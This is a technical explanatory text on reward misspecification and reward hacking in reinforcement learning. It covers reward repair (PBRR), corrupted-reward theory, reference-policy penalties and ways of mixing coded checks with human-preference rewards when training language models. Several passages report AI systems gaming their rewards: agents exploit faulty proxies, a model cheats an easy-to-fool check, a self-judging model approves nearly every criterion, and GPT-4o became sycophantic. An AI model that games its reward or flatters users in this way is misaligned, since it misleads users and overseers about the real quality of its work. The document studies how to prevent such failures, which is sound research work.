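The average favors the $2 flight and gives no sign that the choice is uncertain. But if an hour were worth a little over two dollars to Alice, the $6 flight would be best. An assistant that considered the whole range of trade-offs would identify this as a good time to ask her.

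Their main method, *Multitask Inverse Reward Design* (MIRD), mixes behaviour instead of reward values.

1. It draws a random share, say 30%.
2. It simulates a set of runs, with 30% from an agent that follows the first reward function and the rest from an agent that follows the second.
3. It finds a single reward function that would explain the whole set.

Repeating these steps gives a distribution over reward functions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues proved that an agent following any of them behaves, on average, like a mixture of the two original agents, so it never earns less true reward than the worse of the two. If the original agents would earn 10 and 2, the new one is guaranteed at least 2. When both original agents do the same thing, the new one does too, even if their reward numbers differ.

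That is reassuring only if at least one source is right overall. Each source might be wrong about a different item, so a second version, MIRD-IF, also considers reward functions that combine weights from both sources.

In a toy kitchen, an agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast, and none of these steps is reversible. One source assigns a reward of 3 to cake and 0 to toast, the other assigns 0 to cake and 3 to toast, and both assign 1 to pasta. An agent that tries to keep its options open should make dough under MIRD, since one source rewards cake and the other toast. Under MIRD-IF it should save the flour, because both high values might be mistakes, which would leave pasta as the best dish. The agents behaved this way, but the kitchen was tiny and the researchers had specified the rewards by hand. In a realistic environment, drawing each sample could take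 a prohibitive amount of computing.

### No cure without assumptions

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* that no agent, however clever, can work out from the rewards alone which ones are wrong. In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the reward that the agent observes. One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward.

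The proof pairs every possible world with a mirror image. A true reward of 0.9 in one world is 0.1 in the other, but the corruption also differs, so the agent observes the same rewards in both. Since it can't tell the worlds apart, it behaves the same way in each. Suppose the best policy earns 100 over some period and the worst earns 0. An agent that earns 80 in the first world earns 20 in its mirror image, 80 short of the best possible there. The most it can guarantee across both worlds is 50. In general, any agent's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

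The theorem allows any kind of corruption, so it is mainly a reason to state what one assumes about it. Everitt and colleagues assume that some states are certainly safe and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt. They reject the more obvious assumption, that the observed reward is always close to the true one, like the bias of 0.5 in the opening calculation, because all their examples violate it. In the shower example, the observed reward is 1 and the true reward may be 0. Even under their assumptions, and in environments that are easy in other ways, agents that use Bayes' rule to compensate for corruption can do almost as badly as possible.

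They found two partial remedies. The first is to give the agent richer data than the reward for its current state. For instance, a person who watches a recording of the robot in the shower doesn't depend on its broken sensor. This works only if the extra source is reliable where the first one fails. The theorem applies equally to rewards that people give.

The second remedy is *quantilisation*, which means choosing at random among the good options instead of always taking the best. Suppose 100 states have high observed rewards, and only the top five are corrupt. An agent that maximises observed reward will settle in a corrupt state, while one that picks among the 100 at random will do so 5% of the time. This gives up some reward everywhere to avoid a disaster in a few places, so it is worthwhile only if good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

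A proxy can thus be accurate almost everywhere and still produce terrible behaviour, because optimisation leads the agent to the few places where the proxy is wrong. This also suggests that correcting the proxy in those places might be enough.

### Preference-based reward repair

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues developed this idea into *Preference-Based Reward Repair* (PBRR). They write the true reward as the proxy plus a correction,

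r(s, a, s′) = proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′),

where s′ is the next state and g is a neural network that starts at zero. The method also needs a *reference policy*, an existing policy that doesn't have to be good. Each round has four steps.

1. Train a policy on the proxy plus the current correction.
2. Record runs of this policy and of the reference policy.
3. Ask which run is better in each pair, always with one run from each policy.
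4. Fit g again to all the comparisons so far.

Comparing the trained policy with the reference policy is a direct way to expose reward hacking. If the agent has found a loophole, its runs will score higher on the proxy reward, but a judge will prefer the reference policy's runs.

More than one repair to the reward can fit the judge's answer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the proxy in the traffic simulation gives a total of 10 to cars that block the on-ramp, 8 to cars that speed up and merge, and 6 to cars that slow down and merge, which is what the reference policy does. The judge prefers slow merging to blocking. For the Bradley-Terry formula to predict this preference with probability 0.88, slow merging must score 2 points higher than blocking. It now scores 4 points lower, so the gap has to change by 6. The method could raise slow merging to 12 or lower blocking to 4.

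The first option makes the agent copy the reference policy. The second leads it to try fast merging, which still has a score of 8. PBRR favours the second by adding two penalties to the usual loss:

loss = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻.

L_pref is the standard loss for fitting comparisons, applied to the corrected reward. L⁺ is the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)² over the pairs that the original proxy ranks in the same order as the judge, where g(τ) is the total correction for run τ. It discourages changes where the proxy was already right. L⁻ is the average of g(τ)² over the pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly, counting only the preferred run. Raising the reward for slow merging, the preferred run, by 6 points would add 36 to this term for that pair, while lowering the reward for blocking by 6 would add nothing.

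The design suits a proxy that is too generous, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues believe most hacked rewards are. It encourages exploration the way optimistic starting values do for Sarsa(λ). Both penalties weaken as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so enough evidence can still raise a reward that was too low.

The same caution can make the method stop too soon. If the judge prefers fast merging to slow merging, and the proxy already ranks them that way, the feedback changes little. The method may then never try a fourth manoeuvre that is even better but has a proxy score of 5.

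### Four tasks and simulated judges

The experiments used four tasks that earlier researchers had built to study reward hacking, including three of the simulations from Pan and colleagues.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | What an agent trained on it does | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Leaves out the political cost of restrictions | Keeps strict rules when few people are infected | Imitates real government strategies |
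| Glucose | Rewards low treatment costs instead of health | Sacrifices the patient's health to save money | Imitates a few runs of a standard controller |
| Traffic | Rewards average velocity instead of short commutes | Blocks the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of a model of human drivers |
| Tomatoes | Rewards standing at a sprinkler that makes plants look watered | Stays at the sprinkler | Waters only some of the plants |

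In the glucose task, Pan and colleagues treated cost as the true objective and health risk as the proxy, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later swapped the two.

A program answered every question in place of human judges. It compared the two runs' returns under the true reward and chose between them at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities. Its answers were therefore occasionally wrong, but they had no systematic bias, were unaffected by fatigue and always took the entire run into account. A human judge who notices restrictions more readily than the infections they prevent would lead the method to change a part of the pandemic reward that was already correct.

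People would also find this much labelling a burden. Each round used 361 comparisons for the traffic and tomato tasks, 1,521 for glucose and 6,241 for the pandemic. At four seconds each, a typical time for the short clips in the 2017 Atari experiments, one pandemic round would take about seven hours, and longer in practice because a run of 192 steps takes longer to judge than a clip. But the 361 pairs reused the same 38 runs, 19 from each policy, so a person might save time by ranking or rating the runs instead.

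Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with five alternatives. One collected no comparisons and penalised the agent for departing from the reference policy. Two learned a reward from scratch, one with such a penalty and one without. The other two, like PBRR, learned a correction to the proxy, but used the ordinary loss. One of these also included the penalty.

After its first two updates, PBRR was well ahead of all five in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, traffic, it matched the method that learned from scratch without a penalty. By the end of training, it had matched or beaten every alternative in every task, and its policies outperformed all four reference policies. The original results averaged three runs per method, and the researchers then added six more, mostly with fewer rounds of comparisons. Across the nine runs, PBRR was significantly better than each alternative in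 at least one round in every task except traffic. No alternative was significantly better than PBRR after PBRR began collecting comparisons.

Some of the other methods eventually caught up, but their performance often rose and fell from one round to the next, so a designer without access to the true reward wouldn't know when to stop.

### What went wrong for the alternatives

The tomato task is simple enough to show why learning from scratch was unstable. The true reward counts each plant once, on the first visit. In many of the first 1,800 comparisons, the run that visited more plants was better, so the method learned to reward the agent for being at a plant. The agent then stood at one plant for the rest of the run.

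Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse this kind of error, in which a learned reward mixes the true reward r with the value V of being in a good position:

learned reward = (1 − m)r + mV,

apart from a change of scale or a constant. Even a small m can be disastrous. Suppose waiting next to the goal has a true reward of 0 and a value of 10, because the agent can collect about 10 points by stepping forward. With m = 0.05, waiting earns 0.5 per step. At γ = 0.99, waiting forever is then worth 50, and finishing is worth only about 10. This is the problem of positive circuits again, this time without a generous trainer.

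The method in *Residual Reward Models* also learns a term to add to a hand-written reward, using a network that takes the original reward value as an input. Unlike PBRR, it uses an ordinary loss and compares pairs of runs from the current policy whose ranking is most uncertain. In the tomato task, all those runs headed for the sprinkler. The runs that touched more plants on the way were preferred, so the method raised the reward for that part of the grid, and the agent never visited the other half. The method had done better on robot tasks, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect this was because the hand-written rewards there already led to real progress.

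The researchers tested each of PBRR's two features without the other. With PBRR's usual comparisons but the ordinary loss, performance was lower and less stable in all four tasks, and in the tomato task the agent copied the reference policy's route to three plants. Residual reward methods given the new loss still needed more comparisons than PBRR in every task except traffic. Removing the L⁺ penalty from the loss hurt most in the pandemic task, and removing the L⁻ penalty hurt most in the glucose task, but in the other two tasks either penalty was enough by itself.

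The theory supports a narrower claim, that once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This assumes that judges never err, always compare runs by how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour, and compare every pair of possible runs. A second result limits the total shortfall over T rounds to roughly the square root of T, so the average per round shrinks as T grows. But this result applies to a variant with extra exploration, which the researchers switched off in the main experiments.

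### Staying close to a reference policy

A designer can also limit how far the agent exploits the proxy, rather than correct it. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume the proxy correlates with the true reward in the situations that a reference policy visits. They call it reward hacking if optimising the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy. The correlation may not hold in situations the reference policy rarely visits, so they penalise the agent for spending time there.

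Their measure of departure is the χ² divergence between the two policies' visits,

χ² = Σ μ_ref × (μ/μ_ref − 1)²,

where μ is the share of time the new policy spends on each pair of state and action and μ_ref is the reference policy's share. If the share for one pair goes from 20% to 40%, this adds 0.2. If it goes from 1% to 50%, this adds 24.

The correlation ρ determines how strong the penalty has to be. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an error that is unrelated to it. When the agent changes where it spends its time, the average error can grow by at most √χ². Therefore

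true gain ≥ [proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ²] / ρ.

Suppose a policy gains 1.5 on the proxy with √χ² = 2. If ρ = 0.8, the true gain is at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8, or about 0.38. If ρ = 0.6, the lower bound falls to −0.17, so the policy could be worse than the reference. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the corresponding penalty strength as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − ρ²). A designer who cannot observe the true reward has to guess ρ.

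A common alternative compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state, but this can miss a large change in behaviour. For example, a car that takes one wrong turn and then drives normally has almost the same action probabilities as the reference policy, yet it spends the rest of the trip on roads that policy never uses. In Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, the penalty on visits led to better true performance in every environment, while the penalty on actions was hard to tune in some.

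The limit's main advantage over repair is that it needs no new human labels. But it works best when the reference policy is already good. If that policy is poor, a strong penalty keeps the agent close to poor behaviour, and a weak penalty lets it hack the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give this as the reason PBRR did better than the penalty alone, even though they had used the true reward to choose the penalty's form and, in most tasks, its strength. PBRR uses the reference policy for comparison and, in every task except the tomato one, as the starting point for training, but it does not penalise the agent for moving away from that policy. It did about as well when the comparisons used a randomly initialised policy instead.

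### When repair should beat learning from scratch

Repair has the clearest advantage when the proxy is wrong in only a few places and optimizing it leads the agent to them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues construct an extreme case with n options, in which the proxy overrates one bad option and otherwise ranks the best one first. PBRR needs a single comparison to demote the bad option. A method that corrects the proxy in the same way but compares options at random needs n/2 on average, or 50 for 100 options, because it can't correct the error until the bad option comes up.

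PBRR can work even if the proxy doesn't overstate the reward. With a tomato reward that penalised visits to three of the plants, PBRR still came close to the best possible performance, though it needed more comparisons. In traffic, one round of comparisons was enough to repair a reward that left out speed, the main purpose of the task.

The coded reward must still contain some information. PBRR failed to reach near-optimal performance when the tomato proxy was replaced with a random neural network, and the PBRR paper recommends learning from scratch in such cases. This agrees with the opening calculation, in which a coded value is worth σ²/b² ratings. A very large bias makes it worth almost nothing, and a large supply of unbiased labels makes even a good proxy unnecessary.

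Unreliable labels also weaken the case for repair. In the tomato task, PBRR tolerated slightly noisier judgements but performed worse when the noise doubled. At that level, a judge who would have ranked a given pair correctly 90% of the time did so only 75% of the time. Even after repair, the reward is still a proxy. New policies trained on the repaired rewards did well in the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks, but performance in the glucose task fell when training went on much longer than it had during the repair.

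Before deciding whether to repair the proxy or start from scratch, a designer could have people compare a small batch of varied, ordinary attempts at the task and count how often the proxy's rankings match theirs. Agreement near 50% would suggest starting from scratch. Comparing only the fully trained agent's attempts would be misleading, because a proxy with a single loophole can rank nearly all of those wrongly and still be well worth repairing.

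## How are coded checks and human preferences combined in training language models?

People ask the same language model to solve equations and to write condolence letters. A program can check the solution to an equation, but nobody has a program that recognises a tactful letter, so for the letter developers use a reward model fitted to human preferences. According to *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), developers train recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, with both reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) because the two methods have complementary strengths.

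Developers combine the signals in four main ways. In the table, x is the prompt, y is the response, c(x, y) is the result of a coded check, and m(x, y) is the reward model's score.

| Arrangement | Reward or procedure | What sets the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Different signals for different tasks | c(x, y) if the answer is checkable, otherwise m(x, y) | The mix of prompts |
| Successive stages | Train on c, then continue from the resulting policy with m | The order and length of the stages |
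| Weighted sum | w₁c(x, y) + w₂m(x, y) | The coefficients and the spread of each reward |
| Condition | m(x, y) counts only if c(x, y) reaches a threshold | The threshold and the range of m |

### A signal for each kind of task

Many current systems train with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm gives each response the advantage

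A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Because of the division, a maths prompt with rewards of 0 and 1 can affect the model as much as a letter-writing prompt with rewards between −20 and 20. So if each prompt has only one kind of reward, the balance between the two kinds depends mainly on how many prompts of each the developer includes. Maths prompts don't count towards this balance when every response passes or every response fails, because all the advantages are then zero.

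Models trained only on checkable tasks tend to do poorly on other tasks. Bhaskar and colleagues trained small models to reason before answering everyday requests, using a preference reward model to score the answers. On chat and creative writing, these models scored 10 to 25 points higher on average than similar models trained on maths. The training data also differed, so the difference in reward may not explain the whole gap.

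Preference rewards can also fail to capture how well a model follows precise instructions. Reinforcement learning raised the average chat score of a model based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 19.4 to 44.0, but its score on IFBench, a test of following such instructions, fell from 24.8 to 22.1. A model based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 18 points on chat and lost nearly two on IFBench. A program can check many of these instructions, such as whether a word appears three times, so a developer could add prompts containing them to the training data and score the responses with a coded reward.

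Using either coded checks or human preferences for each prompt doesn't help when a single response has to meet both standards. For example, a program should pass its tests and be readable, but if a developer scores responses to coding prompts only with tests, training doesn't reward readability.

### Training in stages: DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek began with coded rewards and added human preferences later. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on example responses. On maths and coding problems, the model received the usual 0-or-1 reward for correctness, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for this work because the model being trained can exploit their errors during long training, and retraining them takes extra computing.

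*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the model learned to reason well but produced output that was hard to read and mixed languages. Neither fault affects a reward that depends only on whether the solution is correct.

DeepSeek therefore built a second model, DeepSeek-R1, in several stages. It fine-tuned the model on examples before reinforcement learning, and later added rewards for general helpfulness and harmlessness. In the last stage of reinforcement learning, coded checks still scored the reasoning problems, while reward models scored general requests. DeepSeek reportedly used the preference rewards only for the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led to reward hacking.

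DeepSeek published the work in *Nature* in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025). R1-Zero scored 77.9% on a maths benchmark and R1 scored 79.8%, according to the press release from Nature Asia, so the extra stages did not reduce the model's mathematical ability. R1 still mixed languages occasionally. The comparison doesn't separate the preference rewards' effect on readability from that of the fine-tuning examples, which were also meant to improve it.

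Training in stages lets a developer limit the effect of the less reliable signal by using it only briefly, much like stopping early to avoid overoptimisation. But a later stage can undo an earlier one. If DeepSeek had used only general requests at the end, the reward would not have penalised the model for getting worse at maths.

Training on coded rewards and a reward model in separate stages also lets a developer penalize movement away from the initial policy only in the reward-model stage, so the penalty doesn't slow learning from coded rewards. Ackermann and colleagues note that recent projects, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, have dropped this usual penalty when training on coded rewards, but they warn that dropping it with a reward model risks reward hacking.

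### Adding signals: the GPT-4o update

In a weighted sum, every signal affects every response, so adding a new signal can change how much the old ones matter. This happened with the overly flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account in May, it wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. The company considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

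The other changes concerned memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial individually. Testing changes one at a time can miss a problem that they cause together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores a candid reply 0.30 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the comparison by 0.12 towards flattery. The candid reply still leads by 0.18 after any one change, but the flattering reply leads by 0.06 after all three, so a policy that maximises reward switches to it.

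OpenAI has not published the formula or the coefficients, so a weighted sum is only the simplest reading of its account. It also did not explain exactly what the primary signal measured, so the case shows that one reward can weaken another, but not that human feedback overpowered a coded check. Automatic evaluations did not stop the launch, and Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that OpenAI went ahead despite expert testers' concerns about the model's behaviour.

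Developers of the largest commercial models rarely publish such details. Most controlled comparisons come from much smaller models, whose developers disclose their formulas and test one change at a time.

### Why a coefficient is not the real weight

Two rewards with equal coefficients can have very unequal influence. Suppose a model writes four answers to a maths problem. A program marks each answer 0 or 1, and a reward model also scores each one.

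| Answer | Check | Reward model | Plain sum | Sum after normalising each reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.06 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 0 | −0.08 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.46 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.43 |

The wrong answer C gets the highest total when the two scores are simply added. The reward model's scores have about 4.6 times the standard deviation of the check's results, so they dominate the total even though both coefficients are 1. Both correct answers would score higher than C only if the reward model's coefficient were below one sixth.

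Only the spread of the reward model's scores within a group matters here, because GRPO subtracts the group mean. If the reward model gave every answer 100 extra points, they would cancel out.

The spread of the check's scores also changes during training. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 check is √(p(1 − p)). That is 0.5 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.3 at 90% and 0.1 at 99%. As the model improves over that range, the check loses influence relative to a reward model whose scores vary as much as before. A coefficient that was sensible at the start may therefore produce a very different balance later.

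### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO normally adds the rewards together and then normalises the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong et al., 2026) shows that this can discard information. Suppose a model writes two responses, and two checks each give every response 0 or 1. The responses' advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, even though the better response passes one check in the first case and both in the second.

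Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding:

A = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …

It then normalises these sums across the whole batch of prompts to keep update sizes stable. Before this step, totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, while totals of 0 and 2 give −1.41 and 1.41.

Normalising each check separately doesn't resolve every tie. Liu and colleagues give the example of three responses that score (1, 1, 0) on one check and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Each response totals 1, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. GDPO produces nonzero advantages for each check, but they are equal and opposite, so they cancel when the checks have equal coefficients. The developer still has to decide which check matters more.

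In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a small model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for following the required format. Averaged over five runs, accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted responses was 80.7%, compared with 76.3%. When they removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, accuracy stayed about the same, but the model never learned the format.

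Every reward in these experiments was a coded check. The arithmetic is the same for preference scores, but normalising them carries an extra risk. If a reward model gives four nearly identical responses scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03, normalisation makes the differences count as much as if the scores had been 0, 10, 20 and 30, so the language model may learn noise.

Independent evidence is mixed. *LightningRL* (2026) reports that, in models that generate several words at once, training without separate normalisation was noisier and slower and reached a lower peak. Verma, who worked with one or a few graphics processors, lists GDPO among the ideas that failed in his runs.

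In the example with four answers, normalising each reward puts the correct answer A first, but the wrong answer C still ranks above the correct answer B. Because the rewards then have equal influence, a large enough lead in style can outweigh an error. A developer who wants correctness to come first has to build that priority into the reward.

The advantage also applies to the whole response, even if a check concerns only a few words. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the model reprocess its own response with and without the information that a check uses. Words whose predicted probabilities change most get more of that check's credit or blame. In tests on database queries, tool calls and instructions with several constraints, this method converged faster and performed better than the methods they compared it with.

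### Making one reward depend on another

A developer can put correctness first by letting an easy reward count only when a harder one has reached a threshold t:

r_easy counts if r_hard ≥ t, and is replaced by 0 otherwise.

Liu and colleagues tested this on maths problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Short responses are easier to produce than correct ones, and in one training run the models reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps while their accuracy fell.

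On AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, lowering the coefficient for the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong responses by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues then made the length reward conditional on a correct answer.

| Training of a DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters | AIME accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
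|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, independent length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, independent length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The condition raised accuracy on AIME with both algorithms but also led to more long responses. It made the effect of changing the coefficient more predictable, with lower values steadily producing more long responses. AIME is a small test, so gains of a few points are uncertain. Accuracy on the easier MATH benchmark barely changed.

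Even when only correct answers can earn a bonus for brevity, the size of the bonus matters. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, plus a bonus of 1 if it is short. A model that is right 60% of the time but never brief averages 0.6 points, while one that is right 35% of the time but always brief averages 0.7. If the bonus is 0.25 instead, the brief model averages 0.44. Limiting the bonus to correct answers stops a model from earning points for short wrong answers, but it can still raise its score by trading some accuracy for brevity.

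Verma came to a similar solution. His search agent began reward hacking when trained on a linear sum of rewards, so he replaced the sum with rewards that depended on correctness.

The conditional signal can also come from people. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply a check by a learned score:

reward = c(x, y) × D(x, y).

Here c is 1 if the response passes and 0 otherwise, and D is the probability, according to a second model, that a human wrote the response. The second model learns from human examples and the current policy's output, so it adapts as the policy changes. The human examples are demonstrations rather than evaluative feedback, but a preference score between 0 and 1 would fit into the same formula.

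One task was to repair faulty programs. A model trained only to pass the tests often rewrote the whole program, despite instructions not to. Combining the tests with a human-likeness score raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as high as with the tests alone, and kept the edits close in size to those people make. Training on the human-likeness score alone produced small edits but did not improve accuracy.

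Damani and colleagues also used a puzzle task whose check was deliberately easy to cheat. A model trained on the check alone learned to exploit it. With the combined reward, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60% with very little cheating. The second signal made the difference, presumably because the exploits didn't look like human solutions. Requiring a response to pass the check doesn't protect against a faulty check, because a response that cheats also passes.

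### Ranking responses within "pass" and "fail"

Under a strict condition, the model learns nothing when every response fails. A coded check can also reject correct responses. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared coded checkers with a maths reward model on 750 responses to problems whose answers are hard to verify automatically.

| Method | Correct responses it accepted | Wrong responses it accepted |
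|---|---|---|
| Strictest coded checker | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Best coded checker | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% |

Raising the threshold made the reward model stricter, but at a threshold of 7 it accepted fewer correct responses than the best coded checker and still accepted 18% of the wrong ones. The reward model did not reach the checker's precision at any threshold in the table.

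Their method, HERO, uses the check to sort responses into two groups and the reward model to rank them within each group. It rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest in each group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If u is the rescaled score, the reward is

−α + 2αu for a response that fails the check, and
1 − β + 2βu for one that passes.

With α and β both at 0.05, failed responses receive a reward between −0.05 and 0.05, and passing ones receive between 0.95 and 1.05. In the earlier example, A would receive 1.05, B 0.95, C 0.05 and D −0.05. C can no longer receive a higher reward than a correct answer, however highly the reward model scores it.

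If every response fails the coded check, the reward model still ranks them, so training can continue. The small range of its scores doesn't limit its influence, because standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which scales the differences back up. The reward model alone then determines which failed responses training reinforces. This is useful if the checker has rejected correct responses or if some are nearly right, but harmful if the reward model scores a convincing error higher than the other responses.

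Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, on 2,000 problems at a time. They compared HERO with the reward model alone and the checker alone.

| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model | Checker | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
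| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO had the highest average in all six cases, and again in all six with a second model, OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base. With Qwen3-4B-Base, HERO's lead over the better of the two alternatives was smallest after training on hard-to-check problems, but with OctoThinker it was largest after training on those problems. HERO still has a weakness on such problems, because when the checker wrongly rejects a correct answer, HERO places that answer below every answer the checker accepts.

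Ranking the failed responses seems to have contributed most. When Tao and colleagues ranked only those and gave all passing responses the same reward, the score on hard-to-check tests rose from 62.2 to 68.4. A range of 0.05 worked best when the checker was reliable, while 0.1 or 0.2 worked better on mixed problems, where the checker rejected more responses. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with one ten times larger made little difference.

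The results on hard-to-check problems are less certain because another language model graded a single attempt at each one. HERO's reward model was built for mathematics, where people broadly agree on what makes an answer good, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work as well with a model of people's taste in letters or stories.

### Turning human comments into yes-or-no questions

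Wang and colleagues turn human judgements into something closer to checks, rather than combining a check with a preference score. An ordinary reward model gives only relative scores, without reasons. Their method, *Reinforcement Learning with Binary Flexible Feedback* (RLBFF), tests whether a response satisfies a stated principle, such as accuracy or clarity.

The conversion began with 40,821 prompts, each with two responses and up to three written comments per response. More than 7,000 people had written comments. The conversion had four main steps.

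1. A language model listed the principles in each comment, marked each one "yes", "no" or "partially", and quoted the passage that supported it.
2. The researchers removed principles whose quotation did not closely match the comment.
3. They removed everything marked "partially", about 14% of the principles, because people mean different things by it.
4. They kept a principle only if every other person who commented on the response had mentioned something similar.

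For example, if a person writes that some code would be better with comments explaining a changed line, that feedback becomes the principle "includes inline comments" with the answer "no". A reward model then learns to predict the answer from the prompt, the response and the principle. A user can later choose a different principle without retraining the model.

The last step removed most of the data, leaving about 100,000 of the initial 1.2 million principles. To check the quality of the conversion, three volunteers each examined 126 examples, and a majority agreed with the extracted principle in 88.9% of cases.

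Wang and colleagues report that reward models trained this way outperformed Bradley-Terry models trained on comparable data. One scored 81.4% on JudgeBench, a test of how well models judge responses, and ranked first in September 2025. The team also used the method to train Qwen3-32B, which matched or exceeded o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on three chat benchmarks. These benchmarks measure general response quality, so they are weaker evidence of whether the model satisfies each principle.

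Requiring agreement makes the labels more reliable but discards minority views. If only one of three people reports a subtle error, the method drops that principle, even if the person is right. The method also doesn't specify how much each principle should count. Someone still has to decide, for example, whether an accurate but unclear response is better than a clear one with a small mistake.

### Checklists and partial credit

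A checklist handles several requirements at once, often by counting them equally. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, use a language model to turn each prompt into a list of K yes-or-no criteria. Another model judges the response against each one, and the reward is the share it satisfies:

reward = (number of criteria satisfied) / K.

Suppose a prompt asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel". A checklist that scores each requirement separately gives 2/3 to a response that meets two of them, whereas an all-or-nothing check would give it 0. Because the criteria come from the prompt rather than from people's comments on earlier responses, the checklist can miss qualities that the prompt doesn't explicitly request.

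Partial credit helps the model learn from imperfect attempts, but it also rewards incomplete work. Suppose a judge checks five equally weighted criteria and is right about each one 90% of the time. A response that meets only one criterion has an expected reward of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. A response that meets four has an expected reward of 0.74, even though it still fails the task as a whole.

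If success means meeting every criterion, the correct reward is 0 in both cases. The checklist's expected squared error is about 0.09 for the poor response and 0.57 for the nearly complete one. A single overall judgement that wrongly passes failed responses 20% of the time would have an expected squared error of 0.2 for either, so the checklist is more accurate only for the poor response. A developer could give partial credit early in training and require every criterion later, when most responses are nearly complete.

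Dash and colleagues tested checklist rewards on instructions that a program could also check. They trained on a language model's judgements and used the program only for evaluation, which gave them an independent measure of success. The largest gain was 11.1 points on IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions. The quality of both the checklist and the judge affected the gains.

A language model can also judge its own responses during training, which removes the need for a separate judge. In one experiment without safeguards, the model learned to answer "yes" to almost every criterion. Its measured reward rose, but its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% within 400 steps. The safeguards used to prevent this were further training the judge on examples with known answers and adding a penalty for approving too much.
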